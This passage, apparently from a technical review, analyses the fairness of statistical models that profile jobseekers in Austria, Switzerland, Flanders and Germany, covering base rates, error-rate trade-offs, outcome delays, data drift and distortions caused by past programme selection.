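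Critics of AMAS had mainly feared that women would be placed in group C because of low scores, but in this sample high scores place them in group A. *Algorithmic Profiling in the Austrian Labor Market* (Szabo, 2022) used 1,133 people from the same survey, including those aged 25 to 28, and again found that women did better than men. People from other EU countries did better still, with almost half finding work, although the general model gives non-Austrians lower chances. Neither result can be applied to a woman of 45. Achterhold and colleagues also warn that young women may take more short-term jobs, in which case a high re-employment rate would overstate their prospects.

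The test set is also small. Achterhold and colleagues held out 30 per cent of their sample, or about 200 people, and the model placed only about 20 of them in group A. The direction of the gap fits the coefficient for women, but its size could easily differ in another sample.

They then tried to remove the gap. One method, equalised odds post-processing, leaves the model as it is and adjusts its predictions separately for women and men until their error rates are as equal as possible. They applied it to the rebuilt AMAS model and to a logistic regression trained on their own data. In this table, "positive" means placed in group A.

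| | AMAS | AMAS, adjusted | Own regression | Own regression, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 64% | 69% | 65% |
| Precision | 50% | 38% | 55% | 45% |
| True positive rate | 15% | 13% | 31% | 28% |
| False positive rate | 7% | 11% | 13% | 17% |
| Women minus men, share in group A | +19 | +2 | +30 | +3 |
| Women minus men, true positive rate | +19 | −2 | +40 | −1 |
| Women minus men, false positive rate | +19 | +4 | +23 | +3 |

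The adjustment nearly closes every gap, and Achterhold and colleagues consider the loss of performance tolerable. That judgement is generous to AMAS, because after the adjustment 38 per cent of the people in group A find work, compared with about a third of the whole sample, so the model does little better than chance. It also wrongly denies priority to 11 per cent of the people who find no work, up from 7 per cent. The adjusted regression keeps more of its ability to distinguish people who find work from those who don't, though it makes more of these errors.

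### Age in Switzerland

Räz tested fairness by age on much larger Swiss datasets, with between 164,000 and 181,000 jobseekers for each year from 2014 to 2019. About 20 per cent of them became long-term unemployed by his definition, which is based on benefit payments. His main model is an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each variable and terms for some pairs of variables, so people can inspect how each one affects the score. It was nearly as accurate as the most accurate model in the comparison, which is much harder to inspect.

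For the fairness test, Räz took a version from the first round of training and chose the cutoff that found 80 per cent of long-term cases, which gave an accuracy of 63 per cent. With a base rate of about 20 per cent, these figures imply that the cutoff flagged about half of all jobseekers and only a third of those flagged were long-term cases.

Räz compared people aged 15 to 29, 30 to 44 and 45 to 65, and found that false positives, as a share of everyone in the age group, rose with age. The false positive rate, which is a share of only those who did not become long-term unemployed, must rise even more steeply, because fewer older people avoid that outcome. Räz considers the rise unsurprising because the risk of long-term unemployment grows with age.

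He then used post-processing to set a separate cutoff for each age group, aiming to equalise the false positive rates. False positives as a share of everyone in the group became much more equal, though slightly higher for the youngest. Equal rates should produce this difference, because the youngest group has the largest share of people who can be wrongly flagged. But the model now found only 66 per cent of long-term cases, down from 80.

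Räz describes this loss as an expected trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Part of it arises because he adjusted the model for high balanced accuracy and did not hold the share of cases found at 80 per cent. Overall accuracy rose even though the model found fewer cases, so it must also have made fewer false positives. Räz could have equalised the rates and still found 80 per cent of cases by flagging more people, but this would have produced more false positives in every age group. A service would have to choose between missing more cases and wrongly flagging more people.

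The study tests fairness only by age, and Räz calls this work preliminary. He also warns that the records do not always show when the service entered the data. Some predictors might therefore contain information from after registration, which would make all the models look more accurate than they would be in use.

### Why unequal base rates rule out a full pass

In all three places, groups in which the predicted outcome is more common have more false positives. In Flanders and Switzerland, that outcome is staying out of work, which is more common among people of foreign origin and older people. In the Austrian test, it is finding work, which is more common among young women.

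Swiss figures show why this happens. In the 2003 records that Zezulka and Genin use, 51.5 per cent of non-citizens and 35.7 per cent of citizens became long-term unemployed. These rates are far above Räz's 20 per cent, partly because Zezulka and Genin start counting the twelve months later and leave out people who found work before then. Suppose that, in both groups, a model finds 40 per cent of the long-term cases and 61 per cent of its flags are correct.

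Among 1,000 non-citizens, 515 become long-term unemployed and the model flags 206 of them. If these are 61 per cent of all flags, the model flags about 338 non-citizens in total, 132 of them wrongly. Since 485 non-citizens do not become long-term unemployed, the false positive rate is 27.2 per cent. Among 1,000 citizens, the model correctly flags 143 and wrongly flags 91. Since 643 citizens do not become long-term unemployed, their false positive rate is 14.2 per cent.

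The same steps work for any numbers. Let $p$ be the base rate, $\mathrm{TPR}$ the true positive rate and $\mathrm{PPV}$ the precision, meaning the share of flags that are correct. Correct flags make up a share $p \cdot \mathrm{TPR}$ of the group. All flags together make up this share divided by $\mathrm{PPV}$, and subtracting the correct ones leaves the wrong ones:

$$\frac{p \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{PPV}} - p \cdot \mathrm{TPR} = p \cdot \mathrm{TPR} \cdot \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}$$

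Dividing by the share of people who do not become long-term unemployed, $1-p$, gives the false positive rate:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}} \cdot \mathrm{TPR}$$

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, only the first factor can differ, and it rises with the base rate. With a precision of 0.61 and a true positive rate of 0.40, the Swiss base rates give these results:

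| | Base rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 43.6% | 19.8% |
| Men | 39.7% | 16.8% |
| Non-citizens | 51.5% | 27.2% |
| Citizens | 35.7% | 14.2% |

A model with equal precision and equal true positive rates therefore fails separation for both pairs of groups, because its false positive rates differ slightly by gender and by almost two to one by citizenship. It also fails to meet sufficiency in full, which covers people the model does not flag as well as those it does. Among people not flagged, about 47 per cent of non-citizens and 28 per cent of citizens become long-term unemployed.

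If a service required equal false positive rates, the model would have to differ between citizens and non-citizens in its precision or in the share of long-term cases it finds. To lower the rate for non-citizens to the citizens' 14.2 per cent at the same precision, the model could find only 21 per cent of non-citizens' long-term cases, compared with 40 per cent for citizens. If it still had to find 40 per cent, 75 per cent of its flags for non-citizens would have to be correct, compared with 61 per cent for citizens.

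A perfect model satisfies both separation and sufficiency, but it still fails statistical parity because it flags each group at its own base rate.

Statistical parity conflicts with each of the other two criteria separately. If every score were equally common in both groups and meant the same risk in both, the groups would have the same base rate, so parity and sufficiency cannot both hold when base rates differ. For parity and separation, suppose that both groups have the same true and false positive rates. The share of group $a$ that the model flags is then

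$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = \mathrm{FPR} + p_a\,(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})$$

If the groups' base rates differ, this share is the same for both only when the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, in which case a flag carries no information about who will become long-term unemployed.

This explains how the adjustment in the Austrian audit brought AMAS close to both parity and separation, even though Achterhold and colleagues note that the two contradict each other in theory. The adjusted model hardly distinguishes people who find work from people who do not, with a true positive rate of 13 per cent and a false positive rate of 11 per cent.

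So no model can meet all the group criteria while base rates differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a version of the conflict between separation and sufficiency for risk scores in 2016, and Chouldechova published the formula for flags in 2017. Zezulka and Genin think such proofs give the field "an air of tragedy", although the proofs limit only how predictions can be distributed, not what happens to people afterwards.

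### Which gaps a better model could close

Any one of the group criteria can be met when base rates are unequal, for example by using a different cutoff for each group. Equal opportunity by nationality could therefore have been met in Germany. Unequal base rates make a gap unavoidable only when a service also requires something else, such as equal precision.

When two groups have equal precision and equal true positive rates, the ratio of their false positive rates depends only on their base rates. For non-citizens and citizens in Switzerland, the ratio is 1.9 however accurate the model is, as long as some flags are wrong. The difference between the rates shrinks as the model improves. If precision rose from 61 to 80 per cent and the true positive rate from 40 to 60 per cent in both groups, the false positive rate would fall from 27.2 to 15.9 per cent for non-citizens and from 14.2 to 8.3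 per cent for citizens. The gap would narrow from 13 points to under 8, but the ratio would stay at 1.9, so a service that tracked only the ratio would miss the improvement.

This matters for the Flemish result, which is a ratio. Struyven presents equal false positive rates as a standard that is independent of existing inequalities in the historical data. Its definition does not mention base rates, but they affect how hard it is to meet. Using the rates worked out above, we can split the Flemish ratio into the three factors of the formula:

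$$2.6 \approx 2.05 \times 0.77 \times 1.66$$

The first factor comes from the base rates of 63 and 45 per cent. The second comes from precision, which is slightly higher for people of foreign origin and so reduces the ratio. The third comes from the true positive rate, the share of long-term cases the model identifies, which is also higher for that group but increases the ratio. If VDAB equalised precision and true positive rates, the ratio would still be about 2, so most of the Flemish gap would remain.

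In the Austrian audit, base rates explain much less of the gap in false positive rates. With AMAS's overall precision of 50 per cent and true positive rate of 15 per cent, the formula gives false positive rates of about 10 per cent for women and 6 per cent for men. The actual gap was 19 points. Even allowing for the small sample, most of the gap seems to come from how this model treats gender.

More informative data may help remove the avoidable part. Szabo compared AMAS with several other types of model, and gave them survey answers on behaviour, attitudes to work and personality as well as the administrative records. A broad mix of variables improved both accuracy and fairness for every type of model, though she still found a general trade-off between the two. Her test set had only 160 people, and an employment service would have to collect the survey answers from everyone who registers.

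## What does the wait for the outcome do to a fairness test?

Equal opportunity, separation and sufficiency all compare predictions with outcomes, so a service cannot test them on the people it has just scored. In Germany, someone who registers on 1 March 2026 cannot become long-term unemployed before March 2027.

The delay counts twice, because a model also has to learn from finished cases. Suppose a service builds a model on 1 January 2026 and scores everyone who registers during that year:

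| Length of the outcome | Newest registrations the model can learn from | Date when the test is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (Flanders) | June 2025 | June 2027 |
| 12 months (Germany) | December 2024 | December 2027 |
| 24 months (Austria, for group C) | December 2023 | December 2028 |

By the time the test is complete, the newest training cases are three years old in Germany and five in Austria. A service could test each month's registrations separately and get a first German result in early 2027, but a single month may contain too few people from a small group to give a reliable rate.

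This delay can go unnoticed in studies of old records. Kern and colleagues trained their models on spells up to the end of 2015 and tested them on 2016. No service could have used such a model in January 2016, because spells that began in December 2015 did not reach twelve months until December 2016. Their fairness results for Germany therefore come from models trained on more recent data than a service could have used, in years when the order of the base rates for Germans and non-Germans was reversing. Kunaschk and Lang (2022), in *Can Algorithms Reliably Predict Long-Term Unemployment in Times of Crisis?*, account for the delay in their yearly tests by predicting each year's outcomes from data two years older.

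### Spells that are still running

All records stop on some date, when some people are still unemployed. Statisticians call these people's unemployment spells censored, because the records show how long each spell has lasted so far but not its final length.

The German records stop in December 2017. If someone registered in July 2017 and left in September, her spell was short, but if she was still registered in December, it might have lasted seven months or three years. Kern and colleagues left out every spell that began in 2017 because all those with a known end would have been short. Had they kept only those, every flag on a 2017 spell would have counted as a false positive, and there would have been no long-term cases from that year for measuring equal opportunity.

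Counting the spells still running as "not long-term" would not have helped, because either shortcut lowers the recorded rate of long-term unemployment most for the group whose registrations are most recent. In Germany, that group would have been non-Germans, whose share of new spells nearly tripled between 2010 and 2016.

Good outcomes are also known sooner than bad ones under the Austrian definition. Someone who finds work quickly can complete the required 180 days within seven or eight months. If someone finds no work, the service has to wait about eighteen months, until fewer than 180 days of the two years remain, before it can record a bad outcome.

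### Equal at nine months, unequal at twelve

An early check can give the wrong result even when it includes everyone. Suppose 1,000 older and 1,000 younger people register in December, and the model flags 400 in each group. In September, 500 people in each group are still registered, including 300 who were flagged. Then apprenticeships start, and many of the younger people leave the register. By December, 400 older people remain, including 240 who were flagged, and 300 younger people remain, including 180 who were flagged.

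| | Month nine, both groups | Month twelve, older | Month twelve, younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Still registered | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 27% | 31% |
| Still registered, among people with a flag | 75% | 60% | 45% |
| Still registered, among people without | 33% | 27% | 20% |

In month nine the model passes every group criterion, which is possible because the groups' base rates are equal. By month twelve the model and its flags are unchanged, but the base rates differ by ten percentage points. Statistical parity and equal opportunity still hold, but separation fails by about five points, and sufficiency fails by fifteen points among flagged people.

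### Ways around the wait

The simplest remedy is a fixed follow-up window. The service runs the fairness test only on people who registered at least twelve months ago. Kern and colleagues did this when they left out 2017. The method avoids guessing how unfinished spells will end, but a service that relies on the result today has to assume that new registrants resemble those of a year or more ago.

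Survival methods, which statisticians developed for data such as time until death, also use the unfinished spells. In the example, the service could look up an earlier year and find that 80 per cent of older people who reached month nine also reached month twelve, but only 60 per cent of younger people. It could then estimate the final rates in September:

$$0.50 \times 0.80 = 0.40 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.50 \times 0.60 = 0.30$$

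This shows the ten-point gap three months early, as long as people leave the register this autumn at the same rate as in the earlier year.

To estimate error rates, the service can instead give more weight to finished cases so that they stand in for unfinished ones. Let $t_i$ be the length of person $i$'s spell, or twelve months if it lasted longer, and let $C$ be the time between a person's registration and the end of the records. The weight is

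$$w_i = \frac{1}{P(C \ge t_i)}$$

If people register evenly through a year and the records stop on 31 December, half of them have at least six months of follow-up. A spell that ended after six months therefore counts twice, and one that ended after eleven months counts twelve times. No spell from that year can pass twelve months before the records stop, so there are no long-term cases to weight. Weighting therefore could not have corrected the German 2017 data without records from earlier years. It also assumes that people with unfinished spells resemble those with finished ones, at least within each group. When the records stop on a fixed date, the unfinished spells belong mostly to recent registrants, so the assumption fails if conditions have just changed.

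*Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) uses such weights in a fairness measure for rankings. The usual measure, the concordance index, is how often the model ranks two people in the order the event happens to them. The new measure computes this separately for each pairing of groups. For a Flemish-style queue, it could show how often a non-citizen who stays unemployed longer than a citizen also ranks ahead of that citizen. The overall index is a weighted average of the separate ones, so it can be high even when the ranking between two particular groups is poor.

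*Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) follows gaps over time instead of measuring them at one fixed point, and tries to separate their causes. In the example, this method would show no gap in month nine and a ten-point gap in month twelve. Both papers use medical cases, such as heart disease and deaths after intensive care. Their methods would need testing on employment records, where people can also stop dealing with the agency.

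Early proxies replace the final outcome with one that arrives sooner. *Predicting Re-Employment* (Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) compares predictions by jobseekers in Germany, their caseworkers and a random forest of whether the jobseeker will be back in work within six months. Using this six-month outcome halves the wait. But a fairness test requires the proxy to lead to the final outcome equally often in each group, and in the example it did not. A service can check this on old cases before it relies on the proxy.

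*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* predicts how many days a person will be unemployed, up to 24 months. An analyst can apply any cutoff to this prediction, but must still wait for the outcome at the cutoff used in the fairness test.

### How the definition moves the result

The studies count different things as long-term unemployment:

| Study | Who counts as long-term unemployed | Records | Base rate |
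|---|---|---|---|
| Kern and colleagues | Unemployed for more than 12 months | Germany, 2010–2016 | 15% |
| Kunaschk and Lang | Unemployed for more than 6 months | Germany, 2018 | 29% |
| Räz | On benefits in each of the first 12 months | Switzerland, 2014–2018 | 20% |
| Zezulka and Genin | Unemployed for 12 months after a programme starts | Switzerland, 2003 | 41% |

The two Swiss rates differ by more than twenty points. (In the 2018 and 2019 records that Räz used for his final test, the rate was lower still, at 18.3 per cent.) Several differences between the studies could contribute:

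- **The starting point.** Räz counts from the beginning of unemployment. Zezulka and Genin count from the start of the programme, and estimate a start date for people who had none.
- **People who left early.** Zezulka and Genin exclude 5,076 people who found work before their estimated start date.
- **Benefits.** Räz counts someone as not long-term unemployed if she misses benefits in any one of the twelve months, even if she has no job.
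- **The sample.** Räz uses records of benefit recipients aged 15 to 65 and counts each person once per two-year period of eligibility. Zezulka and Genin use people aged 24 to 55 in the German-speaking cantons.
- **The period.** At least eleven years separate the two sets of records, so labour market conditions may also have differed.

Zezulka and Genin's final sample has 64,296 people. If they had kept the 5,076 people they excluded and counted them as not long-term unemployed, the rate would have fallen only to about 38 per cent. Most of the gap must come from the other differences, but neither study applies the other's definition to its own records, so we cannot say how much each difference contributes.

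A definition based on benefits also makes the outcome depend on benefit law. Someone whose entitlement ends after nine months can never count as long-term unemployed under Räz's definition, however long she looks for work. Räz thinks that eligibility rules very likely explain some of the effects of age and past contributions on his model's scores. If non-citizens run out of benefits sooner than citizens, his definition would make the gap between the two groups look smaller than a definition based on unemployment would.

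German figures show that changing the cutoff for long-term unemployment can change the gap between groups. From Kunaschk and Lang's breakdown of all registrants and of those who stayed unemployed for more than six months, we can calculate nearly equal rates for 2016, 29.3 per cent for non-Germans and 30.5 per cent for Germans. At twelve months, the rates in Kern and colleagues' data for the same year were about 11 and 13 per cent, which makes non-Germans' risk roughly a sixth lower. The comparison is rough, because non-Germans make up 28 per cent of one sample and about 20 per cent of the other.

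### People who leave without a job

The German study counts people who leave the register early without a job as not long-term unemployed. Flagging such a person therefore counts as a false positive, and not flagging her counts as a correct prediction rather than a missed case. A model trained on these records also learns to predict low risk for people like her.

Neither version of the German study shows which groups leave the register without a job. People without a claim to benefits, who may include recent migrants, young people and parents who have spent years at home, have less reason to stay registered. Others retire, move abroad or start caring for a relative. If non-Germans leave without a job more often than Germans, part of their lower base rate in 2016 could be an artefact of the records, and the model could be missing even more of those who need help than the published false negative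 rates suggest.

A service could count jobs instead, as the Flemish and Austrian services do, but this can produce the opposite error. Because German records omit the self-employed, a jobseeker who opens a shop would seem never to have found work.

It is safer to report long-term unemployment rates under both extreme assumptions, that none or all of the people who left the register for an unknown reason stayed out of work for the year. Suppose that, out of 1,000 recent migrants, 150 stay registered for a year, 650 leave for a recorded job and 200 leave for an unknown reason. Among 1,000 other jobseekers, the figures are 150, 770 and 80. Under the first assumption, which counts only those who stay registered, both groups have a rate of 15 per cent. Under the second, the rates are 35 and 23 per cent. A test based only on the first assumption would show equal base rates, although the true gap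 could be twelve points or more.

### Changes between training and use

Even when all the outcomes are known, a fairness test covers only past cases. Räz trained each of his models on one year of Swiss data and tested it on the next, so every model had about the same amount of data. Accuracy still fell over time, which he attributes to changes in the data. The ranking of the models also changed in the 2019 test, when gradient boosting dropped and logistic regression, previously the weakest, overtook it. Räz does not know why logistic regression improved. He concludes that services need to monitor and retrain their models continuously. He tested his separate cutoffs for age groups only in the first round, so we do not know whether they would have kept false positive rates equal in later years.

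The pandemic was a much harder test. Kunaschk and Lang used German records of 908,844 new unemployment spells from January 2011 to September 2020 to predict who would stay unemployed for more than six months. Their random forest had an area under the ROC curve of 0.69 or 0.70 in every test year from 2013 to 2018. It fell to 0.67 in 2019 and 0.65 in 2020. With a twelve-month outcome, the area fell from 0.75 in 2018 to 0.71 for people who registered between January and March 2020.

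The decline began with people who registered in autumn 2019, before the pandemic. Their six months extended into the first lockdown, in March 2020. No check of the incoming data in 2019 could have caught this, because the change came after the model had scored these people and before their outcomes were known.

The share of people who stayed unemployed for more than six months rose from 28.7 per cent in 2018 to 40.5 per cent in 2020, even though new registrants in 2020 had better work histories. They had been employed for 190 days in the previous year, compared with 170 in 2018, and had earned higher wages in their last job. The number of people unemployed for at least a year also rose, for the first time since 2014, according to IAB (2022), the research institute of the German employment agency.

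Kunaschk and Lang also report that the random forest's maximum accuracy fell from 72.3 to 62.8 per cent. This fall overstates how much the model's predictions worsened, because most of it comes from the higher base rate. A model that predicted long-term unemployment for nobody would have been right 71.3 per cent of the time in 2018 and 59.5 per cent in 2020. The area under the curve is better evidence, because it does not depend directly on the base rate.

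Kunaschk and Lang looked for differences between groups only by work history and industry. The area under the curve fell by between 5 and 6 points for each work-history group (no work, some work or a full year of work before registering). By industry, it fell by 2 points for people from health care and by 10 or 11 for those from construction and manufacturing. They found no clear link between the falls by industry and the rise in long-term unemployment in each industry. The study is not a fairness test because it does not report accuracy by gender or nationality. However, a loss concentrated in construction and manufacturing would probably affect men more than women.

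Their published group shares do show what happened to the base rates:

| Unemployed for more than six months | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 (to September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germans | 30.5% | 29.7% | 39.8% |
| Non-Germans | 29.3% | 26.6% | 42.1% |
| Men | 29.2% | 28.2% | 40.9% |
| Women | 31.3% | 29.4% | 40.0% |

Between 2018 and 2020, non-Germans went from a lower rate than Germans to a higher one, and women went from a higher rate than men to a slightly lower one. The 2020 figures leave out the last three months of the year, so seasonal differences may explain part of these changes. Even so, a model trained in 2018 would have learned gaps that had reversed by 2020. Non-Germans' rate rose by about 15 points and Germans' by 10, so the old scores would probably have underestimated non-Germans' risk more, and sufficiency would have failed even if it had held in 2018.

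Researchers could run a direct test by nationality, because the German records in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* extend to 2021, long enough to follow people who registered in the first months of the pandemic for a full year.

### The criterion that does not have to wait

Statistical parity can be tested without waiting because it does not use the outcome. Zezulka and Genin cite Berk and colleagues, who prefer statistical parity because using a model changes the outcomes needed to test it against other criteria.

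Parity can still fail when the mix of people registering changes. Suppose a model flags 40 per cent of people with a weak work history and 10 per cent of those with a strong one. Two groups each have 500 people of each kind, so the model flags 250 out of 1,000 in each group, or 25 per cent. Then a factory closes, and 500 more people with strong histories register, all from the first group. The model now flags 300 out of 1,500 people in that group, or 20 per cent, while the second group's rate stays at 25 per cent.

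The service would notice this gap in flag rates at once, but could not tell whether it was a problem. If the factory workers soon find new jobs, the model is right to flag few of them. In Germany in 2020, many people with good work histories stayed unemployed for more than six months, and a service could not have learned this from their flag rates.

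## How does past selection into programmes distort the test?

Even when a service knows every outcome, those outcomes reflect the help people received. To decide who should get help next, the service needs to know what would happen without it. If a jobseeker finds work in month ten because she took a computer course, a model trained on these outcomes will predict a low risk for people like her, even though her own risk was low only because of the course. A fairness test on the same records cannot reveal this mistake.

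Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes. Let $D$ be 1 if a person attends a programme and 0 if not. $Y^0$ is 1 if the person would become long-term unemployed without a programme, and $Y^1$ is 1 if she would do so with one. Everyone has both potential outcomes, but the file contains only one of them:

$$Y = (1-D)\,Y^0 + D\,Y^1$$

For someone who attended a programme, $Y^0$, the outcome without one, can never be observed. When a service offers several programmes, each has its own potential outcome. Swiss jobseekers who attended no programme still had a caseworker, who might require them to send a certain number of applications each month, so $Y^0$ is not the outcome without any help.

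### Equal need, unequal records

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have the same 50 per cent risk of long-term unemployment without a programme. Attending it cuts this risk to 30 per cent. Half of the first group attended, but only a tenth of the second.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a programme | 50% | 50% |
| People who attended | 500 | 100 |
| Long-term unemployed, attended | 150 | 30 |
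| Long-term unemployed, did not attend | 250 | 450 |
| Recorded rate | 40% | 48% |

For any group $a$, the recorded rate is the risk without a programme plus the share who attended, multiplied by the programme's average effect on those people:

$$P(Y=1 \mid a) = P(Y^0=1 \mid a) + P(D=1 \mid a)\; E[Y^1 - Y^0 \mid D=1, a]$$

In the first group this is 50 − 0.5 × 20 = 40 per cent.

A model that fits the records gives the first group a score of 0.40 and the second a score of 0.48. Both scores match the recorded rates, so the model passes a sufficiency test. But the groups need help equally, and a Flemish-style queue would put everyone in the second group ahead of everyone in the first because earlier programmes had lowered the first group's recorded rate of long-term unemployment.

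In this example no score occurs in both groups, so sufficiency is easy to satisfy. On a real register, the groups' scores overlap. Suppose that within each group, attendance and the programme's effect are the same at every level of risk. Among people with a score of 0.40, the risk without a programme is then 50 per cent in the first group and 42 per cent in the second. The scores still pass the test, because the recorded rate at that score is 40 per cent in both groups.

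Conversely, a good model can fail the test. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, imagine a school where everyone who sees a tutor passes the exam, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Suppose 40 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls would fail without a tutor, and a model flags exactly these 80 students. The tutor then takes on 20 of the flagged boys, and they pass. In the school's records, the false positive rate is 20 out of 80 for boys, or 25 per cent, and zero for girls. The model fails separation even though it identified exactly who needed a tutor.

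Equal attendance alone would not prevent this. In Coston and colleagues' second classroom example, boys and girls attend tutoring equally often, but the tutoring helps only boys. The boys' false positive rate is again higher.

### Who attended programmes in Switzerland

The Swiss records from 2003 show how misleading a simple comparison of participants with non-participants can be. The table covers the 32,148 people in Zezulka and Genin's simulation. The last column gives their estimate of how each programme would change the average jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment, after adjusting for differences between the two groups.

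| First programme | People | Long-term unemployed | Difference from no programme | Adjusted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23,785 | 41% | | |
| Vocational training | 423 | 28% | −13 | −11 |
| Computer course | 446 | 24% | −17 | −11 |
| Language course | 723 | 48% | +7 | −5 |
| Job-search training | 5,868 | 43% | +2 | +3 |
| Employment programme | 321 | 46% | +5 | +2 |
| Personality training | 582 | 37% | −4 | −2 |

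People who took a language course became long-term unemployed more often than people who attended no programme, yet the adjusted estimate is that these courses lower the risk by about 5 percentage points. The raw rates differ in the other direction because language course participants had worse prospects to begin with. Non-citizens made up 68 per cent of participants, against 37 per cent of people without a programme, and participants' past income was about 11 per cent lower. Participants in computer courses had better prospects, so the unadjusted comparison makes those courses look more effective than they were.

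Two programmes seem to have raised the risk of long-term unemployment, job-search training by about 3 points and employment programmes by about 2. Job-search training was by far the most common programme. Knaus (2020), in *Double Machine Learning based Program Evaluation under Unconfoundedness*, used the same Swiss data and estimated that job-search training reduced time in work by about one month over the 31 months after it began, while vocational, computer and language courses each increased it by about three. A harmful programme distorts a fairness test in the opposite direction from a helpful one, because a group that often attends it has a higher recorded rate of long-term unemployment than its risk without the programme.

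The language-course estimate is an average over all jobseekers, few of whom would ever take such a course. Knaus found that the actual participants gained about 1.5 months less than the average jobseeker would have. Swiss citizens would gain 3.6 months on average, but foreigners only 0.7. The 12-point gap between the simple comparison and the adjusted effect may therefore reflect both the participants' worse prospects and their smaller benefit from the course.

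Selection into these programmes probably contributed very little to the gap between citizens and non-citizens in the Swiss records. Judging from the share of non-citizens in each programme, about 4 per cent of non-citizens and 1 per cent of citizens took a language course, and about 17 per cent of non-citizens and 19 per cent of citizens had job-search training. If we multiply the attendance rates for all six programmes by their average effects, we estimate that the programmes together raised the recorded rate by about 0.1 points for non-citizens and 0.2 points for citizens, compared with a gap of 15.8 points between the groups. By the same calculation, the programmes changed the 3.9-point gap between women and men by less than 0.1 points.

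These figures apply average effects to people who may have benefited more or less than average. Even so, three-quarters of jobseekers attended no programme, and the most common programme had a small effect and was attended at similar rates in each group. The distortion could be larger among people who were likely to attend, such as those who did not speak the local language, or in a service that offered many more places on effective courses.

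### How certain are the effects?

Zezulka and Genin's published intervals are far too narrow. For one of the two programmes with an effect of about −11 points, they report an estimate of −11.12, a standard error of 0.06 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from −11.12 to −11.12. A standard error of 0.06 would give an interval from about −11.24 to −11.00.

The standard error is also implausibly small. Even in the full sample of 64,296 people, only 858 took vocational training, and 29 per cent of them became long-term unemployed. The sampling error in that rate alone is about 1.5 percentage points, or 25 times the published figure. The published errors may cover only the error from averaging the predicted effects over 32,148 people, which would leave out the uncertainty in each prediction. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that they did not account for uncertainty in the individual effects.

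By this rough standard, the benefits of vocational, computer and language courses and the harm from job-search training are still distinguishable from zero, but the effects of employment programmes and personality training are not. Knaus's estimates show more realistic uncertainty. Foreigners' estimated gain of 0.71 months from language courses has a standard error of 0.62, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of half a month to a gain of almost two months.

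### Estimating the risk without a programme

The adjustment relies on three assumptions. The first and most demanding is unconfoundedness:

$$Y^d \perp D \mid A, X$$

Here $\perp$ means "is independent of", $d$ is any of the options and $X$ is everything in the file other than group membership $A$. The condition requires that, among people with identical files, those who attended a programme had the same prospects, on average, as those who did not. To make this plausible, Knaus adjusts for 45 variables, including characteristics of the caseworker and the caseworker's rating of the person's employability as low, medium or high. Zezulka and Genin also use caseworker information for this adjustment, but leave it out of their risk scores. A service can likewise use a variable to adjust for past selection without using it to rank people.

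The second assumption is overlap, which means that each kind of person must have had some chance of each option. Otherwise there would be nobody to compare them with. Knaus keeps only the German-speaking cantons because the rules for assigning people to programmes differed so much between the language regions. To estimate the risk *without* a programme, it is enough that everyone had some chance of not attending one.

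The third assumption is that one person's programme does not change another person's outcome. It fails if a course helps a jobseeker get a job that would otherwise have gone to someone else on the register.

Under these assumptions, an analyst can estimate the risk without a programme in two simple ways. She can fit a model to people who attended no programme and use it to predict everyone's risk, $\hat\mu_0(X)$. Or she can estimate each person's probability of attending, $\hat e(X)$, known as the propensity score, and give extra weight to non-participants who resemble participants. If half of the people with similar files attended, each non-participant among them counts twice.

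Doubly robust estimation combines the two. It starts from the predicted risk and, for people who attended nothing, adds a weighted correction for the prediction error:

$$\hat\Gamma_i = \hat\mu_0(X_i) + \frac{1-D_i}{1-\hat e(X_i)}\,\bigl(Y_i - \hat\mu_0(X_i)\bigr)$$

The average of $\hat\Gamma_i$ over a group estimates its risk without a programme. The first group in the example has a true risk of 50 per cent and a true propensity of 0.5. If both models are correct, each of the 500 participants has a value of 0.5. The 250 non-participants who became long-term unemployed each have 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the 250 who did not have 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5. The group's average is therefore 0.5, which equals its true risk. Individual values can lie outside 0 to 1, so they are not risk scores for individuals.

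The method is called doubly robust because it still works if one of the two models is wrong:

| Predicted risk | Propensity score | Estimated risk without a programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.5 (correct) | 50% |
| 0.4 (wrong) | 0.5 (correct) | 50% |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.2 (wrong) | 50% |
| 0.4 (wrong) | 0.2 (wrong) | 46% |

Knaus estimates both models with random forests, splitting the sample into five parts and predicting each part with models fitted to the other four. This cross-fitting prevents a person's outcome from influencing the prediction it is later used to correct.

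Risk under a programme is hard to estimate when people were unlikely to attend it. Only 1.3 per cent of the Swiss sample took vocational training, so estimating everyone's risk with that training means weighting each participant to represent about 75 people on average. Knaus found some implausibly extreme individual effects and proposed rescaling the weights to control them. The risk without a programme is much easier to estimate, because 74 per cent of people attended none and each of them represents only about 1.35 people.

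### People who found work too early

Zezulka and Genin excluded the 5,076 people who found work before their simulated start date. Including them would have distorted the comparison in another way. A caseworker might plan a course for someone's fourth month of unemployment, but the person finds a job in the second. The file then shows "no programme", just as it would for someone who stayed unemployed and never went on a course. If both count as non-participants, not attending a programme looks more effective than it is, because the group includes people who found work before they could start one. Zezulka and Genin compare this to a patient who recovers before being assigned to a group in a drug trial, and whose recovery should not count in favour of the placebo.

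Knaus also excludes such people, and simulates the start dates using a model of when people with similar characteristics start programmes. If Zezulka and Genin had kept the 5,076 such people in their full sample, the rate of long-term unemployment without a programme would have been about 37 per cent instead of 41 per cent. Every programme would then have looked about 4 percentage points worse in a simple comparison.

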